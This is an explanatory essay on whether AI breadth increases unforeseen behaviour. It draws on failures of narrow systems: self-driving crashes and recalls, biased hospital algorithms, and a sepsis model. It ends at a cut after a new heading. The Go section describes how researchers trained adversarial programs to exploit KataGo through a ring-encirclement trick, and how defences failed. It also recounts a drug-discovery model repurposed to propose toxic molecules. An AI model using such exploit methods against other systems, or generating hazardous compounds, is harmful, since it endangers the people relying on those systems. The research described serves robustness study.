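# Does competence in more domains make an AI system more likely to behave in unforeseen ways?

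## What do breadth and unforeseen behaviour mean?

AI systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program only takes the position of the pieces on a board and returns a move. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude takes whatever a person types or uploads, and may translate a contract, repair software and comment on someone's blood test within the same hour. A common worry about such assistants is that the more areas a system works in, the more chances it has to do something harmful that its developers never thought of.

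In *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether more general systems bring "higher risks and unknowns" than the specialised systems people already know. They also asked what safe trade-offs exist between general systems of limited capability and less general systems of higher capability. The second question only makes sense if generality and capability are different things, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in distinguishing them.

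### Breadth, capability and autonomy

A domain is a kind of task with its own inputs and its own standard of success. In chess, the input is a position and success is a won game. In medical advice, the input is a description of symptoms and success is advice a competent doctor would endorse. Breadth, which much of the literature calls generality, is the number and variety of domains in which a system performs competently. Capability is how well the system performs within a domain. Autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each step.

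*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "capabilities" for both the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, so a "more capable" system may be broader, better at what it already did, or both. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates breadth and depth separately. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that could match people across most mental work.) It grades depth by comparing a system with people, from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, up to "superhuman". Autonomy has its own scale, and a system needs no particular degree of it to earn its grade on the other two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers this an advantage of the scheme.

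Real systems show why it is useful to separate breadth from performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early case of superhuman performance, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Early chatbots were broad but performed less well. According to *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a summary of the scheme, Morris and colleagues classed the first ChatGPT as a general system at the lowest level of performance, though it may have reached the next level in some tasks. They gave AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, the top grade for a single task.

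Autonomy varies separately too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade both generality and autonomy from 0 to 5 and apply the scales to four systems:

| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (conversation only) | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools such as a web browser) | 3 | 3 |

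The most autonomous of the four systems only drives on roads, while ChatGPT-3.5, one of the two broadest, is the least autonomous, since a person has to start every task and check every answer. Claude is equally broad on this scale and differs from ChatGPT-3.5 mainly because it can carry out a long series of actions without supervision. If Claude did something surprising that ChatGPT-3.5 had never done, these grades would give no reason to attribute that to breadth. The grades rest on two researchers' judgement rather than measurement, and all four systems are now old, but they are enough to show that breadth and autonomy don't always go together.

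### Narrow and general-purpose systems

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* uses "general-purpose AI" for any model or system that can do several kinds of work, "rather than being specialised for one specific function or domain". Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as AI that performs only one specific task, such as playing chess, or a few very similar ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts a system as general-purpose if people can adapt it to a wide range of tasks, even if it does not perform them all without being adapted.

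These definitions work well enough for clear cases, but domains are hard to count because there is no natural boundary between one and the next.

Driving is one domain if a shared standard of success (arriving safely and legally) defines a domain, but hundreds if every distinct set of inputs makes a new one. The *Singapore Consensus* treats the self-driving car as a narrow system, which makes driving one domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel speak of a "bundle of tasks" within the domain of driving and navigation, and give Waymo a middling grade for generality on that basis. An engineer testing the car will divide driving much more finely, because motorways, car parks, snow, night, roadworks and a police officer waving traffic through a red light all present different inputs, and a car that copes with one may fail at another. The standard scale of driving automation reflects these differences by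 distinguishing cars that drive themselves under specified conditions (level 4) from those that do so under all conditions (level 5).

Board games raise the same problem. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, which could be counted as three domains, but *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes it as narrow because it learned by playing more than five million games against itself and did not generalise what it had learned. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably agree that it is not very general, because they give board games as an example of a single set of closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective.

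Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold as a single-task system, while Bengio and colleagues list its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI. AlphaFold 3 does handle more classes of molecule, but Bengio and colleagues also call it general-purpose because people can adapt a model that predicts protein structure to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped peptides. How many domains these tasks span depends on who is counting, since a chatbot's user may see one speciality where a biochemist sees several.

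Morris and colleagues measure breadth by the range of tasks in which a system reaches a target level of performance, so the same system counts as narrower when the target is higher. The first ChatGPT was broad by the standard of an unskilled person but much less so by that of a professional. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead consider how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse they are, and they object to sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" with nothing in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches. Other researchers measure generality by success at each level of difficulty, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) measures how much of human cognition a system covers.

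In July 2025 the European Commission published guidance on which models are general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, and it avoided the problem of counting domains. Under the test described in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetical operations to train it and it can produce language, or images or video from text. Models with defined tasks, such as weather modelling, are unlikely to qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This test suits regulators because companies can check whether a model meets it, but it doesn't measure how broad the model is.

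We can still compare the breadth of systems without agreeing on how to count domains. If one system does competently everything that another does, and more, it is broader wherever we draw the lines between domains. Many comparisons are less clear. An assistant that plays chess badly doesn't cover a chess program's one domain, for example, though almost everyone would call the assistant broader. But anyone who makes a claim such as "risk doubles when the number of domains doubles" needs to say how they counted the domains.

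In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish between a "menu" system, which has to solve different tasks from a fixed repertoire, and a general system, which has to solve different tasks without one. A bank's telephone service with two hundred functions is a menu system, and its developers can at least test each function. The developers of a general-purpose assistant have no complete list of tasks to test. They may not even know everything their system can do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training setup.

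### Unforeseen and unwanted

Unforeseen behaviour is behaviour that the developers neither intended nor anticipated, and it can be good or bad. The programmers of a strong chess engine want it to win, but they do not choose its moves and usually could not guess them. Sometimes it plays a move so odd that they take it for a mistake until the game is over. They did not foresee the move, but they are delighted with it. If they could predict every move, the engine would play no better than they do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly describe "creativity" in a system's behaviour as something that can bring greater benefits if designers accept some increase in safety risk.

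Behaviour can also be unwanted but foreseen. Current general-purpose systems sometimes give false information, and they do worse in languages that were less common in their training data. Bengio and colleagues list both faults among the known limitations, and companies release the systems anyway. A Swahili speaker can fairly complain about getting a poorer answer than an English speaker, but the company should have expected it.

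Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which includes both known faults and faults nobody foresaw. A count of failures therefore doesn't measure how often a system behaves in unforeseen ways, and a system with a long record of malfunctions may be quite predictable.

The line between foreseen and unforeseen behaviour is a little blurred, because people can foresee a kind of behaviour without foreseeing any instance of it. A developer may know that a chatbot invents a source in roughly one answer in a hundred without knowing which answer it will be. For safety, the useful test is probably whether the developer knew enough to check for the behaviour or add a safeguard against it. Knowing the kind of behaviour, and roughly where it turns up, is often enough for that. By this test, an invented court case in a lawyer's brief counts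 as foreseen, even if the developer could not have predicted that particular instance. The behaviour that matters for the question of breadth is both unforeseen by this test and harmful.

### Three claims about breadth

People who believe that breadth adds risk may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the other two.

People who say that breadth makes unforeseen behaviour more likely may mean that a broader system is more likely to do something unwanted in at least one of its domains over a given period, such as a year. This probability matters most to the company that has to answer for everything its product does.

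The claim may be that a broader system is more likely to fail in any given use. The relevant figure is then the probability that a use picked at random from all uses of the system goes wrong. Someone with one question to ask cares about this probability and has little reason to care about the company's total number of failures in a year.

Or they may mean that the developers of a broader system are less able to say in advance where it will fail. This is a claim about what people know, and it could be true whatever the rate of failure. A system that fails every day in ways its manual describes is more predictable in this sense than one that fails once in ten years in a way nobody had considered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest something close to this, that general-purpose agents may behave unexpectedly because people apply them in contexts nobody anticipated, but they do not test it.

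Suppose the developers of a translation program extend it to give tax advice, and some of the advice is wrong. Whether the program's overall error rate rises depends on how often people ask about tax, how the error rate for tax compares with the rate for translation, and whether the extra training changed the translations. Either way, the developers may have foreseen the errors. They might have tried a few questions about foreign income before the release, seen wrong answers and added a warning.

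A clean test of any of the three claims would compare systems that differ only in breadth, but such systems are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues report that in the year before their 2026 edition, the systems that were already the broadest improved most in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, so they have also become more capable and autonomous. Scale of use also differs. At least 700 million people a week were using the leading systems by then, and a product with that many users will produce more strange incidents than a specialised tool used in a few hundred laboratories, even if the two are equally reliable.

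The three claims do not cover how severe a failure would be. Bengio and colleagues use a definition of risk that combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and severity depends a good deal on what a system is connected to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade this separately from breadth, as efficacy, which is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. They give Waymo a 4 and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy, but rank ChatGPT-3.5 higher for breadth. A car that misjudges a junction can kill someone, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it.

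## Can a system confined to one domain be unsafe?

Several systems that work in only one domain have injured people or skewed their medical care in ways the developers had not considered, so a system can cause unforeseen harm without being competent in many domains. The best-documented failures come from driving, medicine, drug discovery and the board game Go. In some, the design left out a situation that later arose, the developers measured the wrong thing, or the system was used in a place unlike the one it had learned from. In the others, someone searched for a weakness or used the system for a purpose its makers had never considered.

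### Situations missing from the design

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

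The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software used her past movement and a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") to predict where she would go. It labelled her a vehicle, then "other", switched between those two several times and later labelled her a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Every time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she walked across the road. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

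The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had designed this delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. They assumed the operator would be watching the road and would take over. But the software didn't alert her when the delay began, and she had spent most of the previous five seconds looking down towards her phone. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

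Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system, which had a much narrower task than Uber's system, avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, so it would probably have saved her life.

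The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture, so the software is only part of the explanation. Still, people cross roads between crosswalks every day, and Uber's engineers could correct how the software handled them once they knew about the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

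Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, faced a much rarer situation in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman in the next lane and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024) and could not have predicted the accident (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). But after hitting her, the car pulled forward with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

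According to Fox Business, Exponent found that the car dragged the woman because its software misjudged where she was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. In a recall notice for 950 cars that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which its cars would try to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision, but only if nobody is under the car. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate.

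California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after it happened. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman, 2024). These consequences are a poor measure of how bad the software was, because regulators were also reacting to what the company had told them.

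Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has kept finding gaps of this kind after years of driverless service. It filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Because Waymo owns its cars, a recall usually means changing their software or limiting where they drive.

The December 2025 recall concerned school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until they go off. Waymo had separately designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because the software treated them as blocking it. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway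 Traffic Safety Administration, the older feature had not caused this before the update. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and by 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars.

A year later the regulator was asking whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing came after the fix. In one violation that the Austin school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

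Some of the other recalls involved hazards that the cars had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood carried it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). On faster roads, the software could respond to floods by slowing down without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 cars (NHTSA, 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Waymo's first remedy was to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, which narrowed their operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate).

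Roadworks have proved harder to deal with. In April and May 2026 Waymo cars drove into motorway construction zones 13 times. Six times in Phoenix they passed signs closing the slip road, and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area they drove between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) Waymo explained that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software and returned to motorways on 25 June. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California barred Waymo from the state's motorways, and the company then withdrew from motorways nationwide.

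A second recall in November followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's engineers had clearly considered officers directing traffic, but they seem not to have allowed for the car losing sight of one partway through.

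Not every accident involves unforeseen behaviour. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. This is a well-known hazard, and Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). If that is right, the accident is weak evidence of unforeseen behaviour, though it matters a great deal for other reasons.

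Waymo also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. Even if the claim is true, it is consistent with the recalls, because a car can be unlikely to fail on any given trip while its developers still cannot predict which situation will make it fail next.

### A wrong measure of success

A narrow system can do harm in routine situations if its developers have chosen the wrong target. American hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The developer of one widely used program trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs, because sicker people generally cost more to treat.

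*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had poorer access to it. The program therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

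The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected for extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected.

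The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well, as it was designed to. More careful testing of those predictions would have found nothing wrong, because the error was the decision to predict costs. To find the error, someone had to think of comparing the scores with patients' health, and then of comparing the results by race.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce once somebody had found it. The developer confirmed it in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

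### A change of place

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, offered them a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the score was high. Epic had developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

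Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They used a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63 in Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

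At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. It generated alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. Alerts are most valuable when clinicians have missed something, and the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not promptly received antibiotics.

Part of the gap arose because Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, so distribution shift, the difference between the patients the model had learned from and those in Michigan, can't explain all of it. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (2023) gives better evidence of a shift. In that study, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues applied one definition at nine hospitals, and the model's accuracy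 ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. It tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and where patients had more other illnesses.

A hospital's patient population can also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the model's daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Epic had developed the model years before COVID-19 appeared. Some of the extra alerts may have been useful, since COVID-19 patients were often very ill, but the hospitals had not planned for the increase.

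A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggested another weakness. The model scored 0.87 on predictions from throughout a patient's stay, but 0.53 on predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes it much less useful as an early warning.

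The model did speed up treatment in one emergency department. In a randomised trial there, described in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022), patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The same software can evidently help in one hospital and perform poorly in another, and a hospital can't use the developer's average to predict its own results.

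### An opponent who looks for the gap

Roads and hospitals are messy, so a narrow system might be safer in a domain with fixed rules and complete information, such as Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than any human player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a new program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

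Amateurs can easily beat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers had no reason to suspect this from its results. Strong players rarely build such rings, so KataGo would have met few of them in games against itself, and its record against ordinary opponents was superb. Mishandling a rare position barely lowers a system's average performance when nobody is trying to create that position, but an opponent who has found it can create it in nearly every game.

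In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a version of KataGo whose developers had added examples of the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network. The defences helped against the attacks they were built to stop, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring.

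A computer losing at Go harms nobody, but the case matters because the usual explanations for failure don't apply. No sensor failed, the rules never changed, and the developers had not picked the wrong measure of success. The researchers could not get rid of the weakness even though they knew roughly what it was.

### Use against the system's purpose

A system's developers may also fail to foresee what its users will want from it. Researchers at a small American drug company had a model that proposed new molecules as possible medicines. Like any such tool, it had to avoid molecules likely to be poisonous. While preparing a talk on the misuse of their field, the researchers asked what would happen if someone changed the model to favor poisonous molecules instead.

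*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that the drug-discovery model generated about 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and molecules new to the researchers. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. Making them would also take skills and materials that the model does not provide.

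The model was doing the same kind of work as before, with the same kind of output. To avoid toxic molecules, it had to be able to recognise them, and that ability was also useful to anyone who wanted to produce them. The model did what its users asked, so the output was not a malfunction. The unforeseen part was the use, which Urbina and colleagues admitted they had barely considered in decades of designing drugs with computers.

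### More situations than anyone can list

Most of these failures happened because even one domain contains far more situations than its developers can examine. Suppose an engineer describes a road scene by ten features, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, and allows five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, without counting the movements of other vehicles. Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no program could train on more than a tiny fraction of them.

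Developers rely on their systems to generalise from situations they have covered to ones they haven't. The school-bus fault shows how this can fail even when each part of the design makes sense. Waymo had rules for stopping at school buses and for keeping out of a bus's way. The fault occurred because the two rules interacted, and only after an update to a third part of the software.

A narrow system may also lack the knowledge it would need to notice that a situation is unusual. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a rolling police roadblock after he moved to California. He had never heard of the practice, but he saw police cars weaving across the lanes with their lights on and stayed behind them. He relied on what he knew about police officers, little of which had to do with driving. The health-care program, by contrast, had no information about why two equally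 sick people might have different medical bills.

This explanation does not fit every case. The car in San Antonio had detected the flood but failed in how it responded. KataGo's failure involved capturing stones, which was within its expertise. Wider knowledge might not have prevented the other failures, because a system can have a relevant fact and still not use it.

One could object that these developers were simply careless, and that a well-run company could make a narrow system safe. The objection has some force, because Uber could have foreseen its crash. It knew enough to check for the behaviour or guard against it, since everyone knows that pedestrians cross where they shouldn't. The NTSB wrote of Uber's failure to manage an "anticipated" risk. Cruise's crash was harder to foresee, because few engineers would think to test what happens after another driver throws a person under the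 car.

A system confined to one domain can fail again even after its developers try to fix the problem. KataGo lost to new versions of an attack that its developers had trained it against. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again a few months after an update meant to prevent this. In both cases, the developers knew the general kind of failure and were working to stop it, so carelessness does not explain why it recurred. They had not covered every version that could arise within the domain.

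### Limited kinds of harm, many copies

The failures of narrow systems are at least limited in kind, which is a real advantage. A sepsis model can miss a case or raise a false alarm, but it can't crash a car or empty a bank account. Its developers may be unable to list every situation it will encounter, but they can list nearly all the ways its output could hurt someone.

Designers can therefore guard against a harm without knowing what will cause it. Volvo's emergency braking only had to detect a person in the car's path, whether or not anyone at Uber had thought about jaywalkers. Likewise, a hospital can tell staff to keep looking for sepsis even when the software hasn't raised an alert, which protects patients whatever the reason for a missed alert.

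But a harm that is limited in kind can still be severe. The drug-discovery model only designs molecules, yet some of those molecules could in principle kill a great many people.

The total harm also depends on how many copies of a system are in use. Suppose a fault in a medical program harms one patient in every 100,000 it assesses. A hospital that uses the program on 10,000 patients a year would see one such case every ten years on average, and its staff might never connect it with the software. If a thousand hospitals of that size use the program, the expected total is 100 cases a year, even though the risk at each hospital and the kind of harm are the same as before.

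These numbers are plausible. Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model when Wong and colleagues tested it. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that health systems apply programs like the one they studied to about 200 million people in the United States a year. That figure covers many companies' products, but if several of them use cost as a stand-in for need, they may well share the same bias.

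Copies of a system also tend to fail together. In the filing on construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,871 recalled cars had the defect. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but their habits differ, so a confusing layout of cones is less likely to mislead all of them. If a fleet of identical cars and a mixed group of drivers have the same average error rate, they will make about the same number of errors over a year, but the fleet's errors will come in clusters. A cluster can overwhelm a road crew or a hospital ward that could have dealt with the same errors one at a time.

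However, a company can correct identical copies together. Waymo sent its school-bus update to the whole fleet in 12 days, which is too little time to retrain 3,067 human drivers. The fault had also reached the cars through a software release, which Waymo sent out widely in mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September.

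## Why might a system that works in many domains be harder to foresee?

Developers of narrow AI systems already fail to foresee some of the situations their systems meet. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, written when general-purpose AI was still hypothetical, philosopher Nick Bostrom and AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why breadth might make this worse. They thought people could imagine fairly easily what might go wrong with AI in a single domain, but that a system working across many unpredictable contexts posed "a qualitatively different class of problem".

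### From the toaster to the general system

The argument starts from how engineers make ordinary devices safe. The designers of a nuclear reactor consider what could happen inside it, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and build it so that none of these events causes a catastrophe. The designer of a toaster considers what a heating element does to bread. The toaster contains no record of what it is for. If someone puts a cloth in it, it heats the cloth as it would heat bread, and the cloth may catch fire.

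A general system would constantly face situations that nobody had planned for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine it working in thousands of contexts, including some that neither its designers nor its users have thought of and some that no human has ever encountered. They model this generality on the human mind. People can learn to build hives like bees and dams like beavers, and they have walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had to cope with a vacuum.

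If designers can't list the contexts, they can't write down the right action for each one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that a short rule about actions would work either. People farm, fish, drive lorries and write novels in order to eat, and no short description of their movements covers all these activities, but they all result in somebody being fed. Designers would therefore have to define good behaviour by its results, for example as any action whose consequences do not harm people. This works only if the system, unlike a toaster, can predict the consequences of its own actions.

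Engineers can't observe how a system that works in many domains will behave in every context, so to check that it is safe they have to verify which outcomes it is searching for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare these engineers to one who doesn't know whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who assures everyone that the design is very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a system that solves problems nobody foresaw.

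### How well the premises hold up

Engineers can also fail to foresee how a system with a single purpose will behave. In 1979 more than half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The plant's designers had not conceived that pockets of steam could give the operators misleading information, or that zirconium in the reactor could react with water, according to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on accidents of this kind. They missed these possibilities even though the reactor was built only to generate power and they had every reason to think hard about what could go wrong. A general system probably differs only in degree, in that its designers foresee a smaller share of the events that matter.

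*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that evaluators of a task-specific system can define its inputs and restrict its uses, so they know it will only operate within the range they examined. A general-purpose system has no such range. Testing a narrow system is harder than this suggests, since nobody can try every road scene or every position in Go. But testers of a Go system know from the rules what any possible input will look like, whereas testers of a general assistant can't know what people will type into it.

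Bostrom and Yudkowsky write about contexts, which are not the same as domains. On their argument, a system's behavior is hard to foresee when the range of situations it may face is open-ended, which has little to do with how many domains it covers. A bank's telephone menu may cover many tasks, but its developers know them all. A self-driving car keeps meeting new contexts even though it has only one job. General-purpose assistants cover many domains and also face an open-ended range of situations, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the second for an effect of the first.

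The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that people often discover new kinds of failure soon after a general-purpose system's release, even when its developers evaluated it beforehand. We would expect this if working in many domains made a system's behavior harder to foresee. However, the finding covers only general-purpose systems, and recalls of self-driving cars, which work in a single domain, follow much the same pattern.

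Deep Blue is a problem for the next step in the argument, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky partly recognise. Its programmers could not store a good move for every one of the vast number of possible positions, and moves they chose themselves would not have beaten Kasparov. They gave up the ability to predict its moves and instead defined the result they wanted, a won game. So designers can be forced to specify results instead of actions even for a program with a single domain, if it has to be good enough at a hard enough task.

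Breadth might still matter because success is harder to define outside chess, whose rules define exactly what counts as a win. General-purpose AI often produces arguments and judgements, which have no comparable definition of correctness, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) notes in a discussion of policing. Behaviour that is harmless in one setting may also do harm in another. But the same work describes tests in which general-purpose models wrote code that passed automatic checks of whether it worked, yet was frequently still unfit for use.

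How hard it is to define success seems to depend mainly on the domain, rather than on how many domains a system covers. Programming is a single domain, and so is choosing patients for extra care, where a hospital program predicted costs when it should have predicted illness. Breadth matters indirectly, because a broader system is more likely to cover some domains where success is hard to define.

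Bostrom and Yudkowsky also move rather quickly from "designers can't specify the actions" to "designers must specify the consequences". Developers of current assistants mostly do something in between, training the system on examples of good and bad answers and relying on it to generalise to requests that the examples don't cover. Specifying consequences would also be difficult, because the system has to predict them correctly. Deep Blue could do that well partly because nothing outside the board affects a game of chess. When someone acts on advice about a divorce, no program can search the possible consequences the way Deep Blue searched chess moves.

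Knowing what a system is trying to do is not enough to predict its results. An assistant trying to help a patient with a headache might give harmful advice by recommending a common painkiller, unaware that the patient takes a drug that makes the painkiller dangerous. Deep Blue's programmers could trust the outcome of its games because they knew both that it aimed to win and that it played extremely well. A general system may be excellent in some domains and mediocre in others, so even a verified good aim is a weaker guarantee of good results than it was for Deep Blue.

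### Predicting something more capable than oneself

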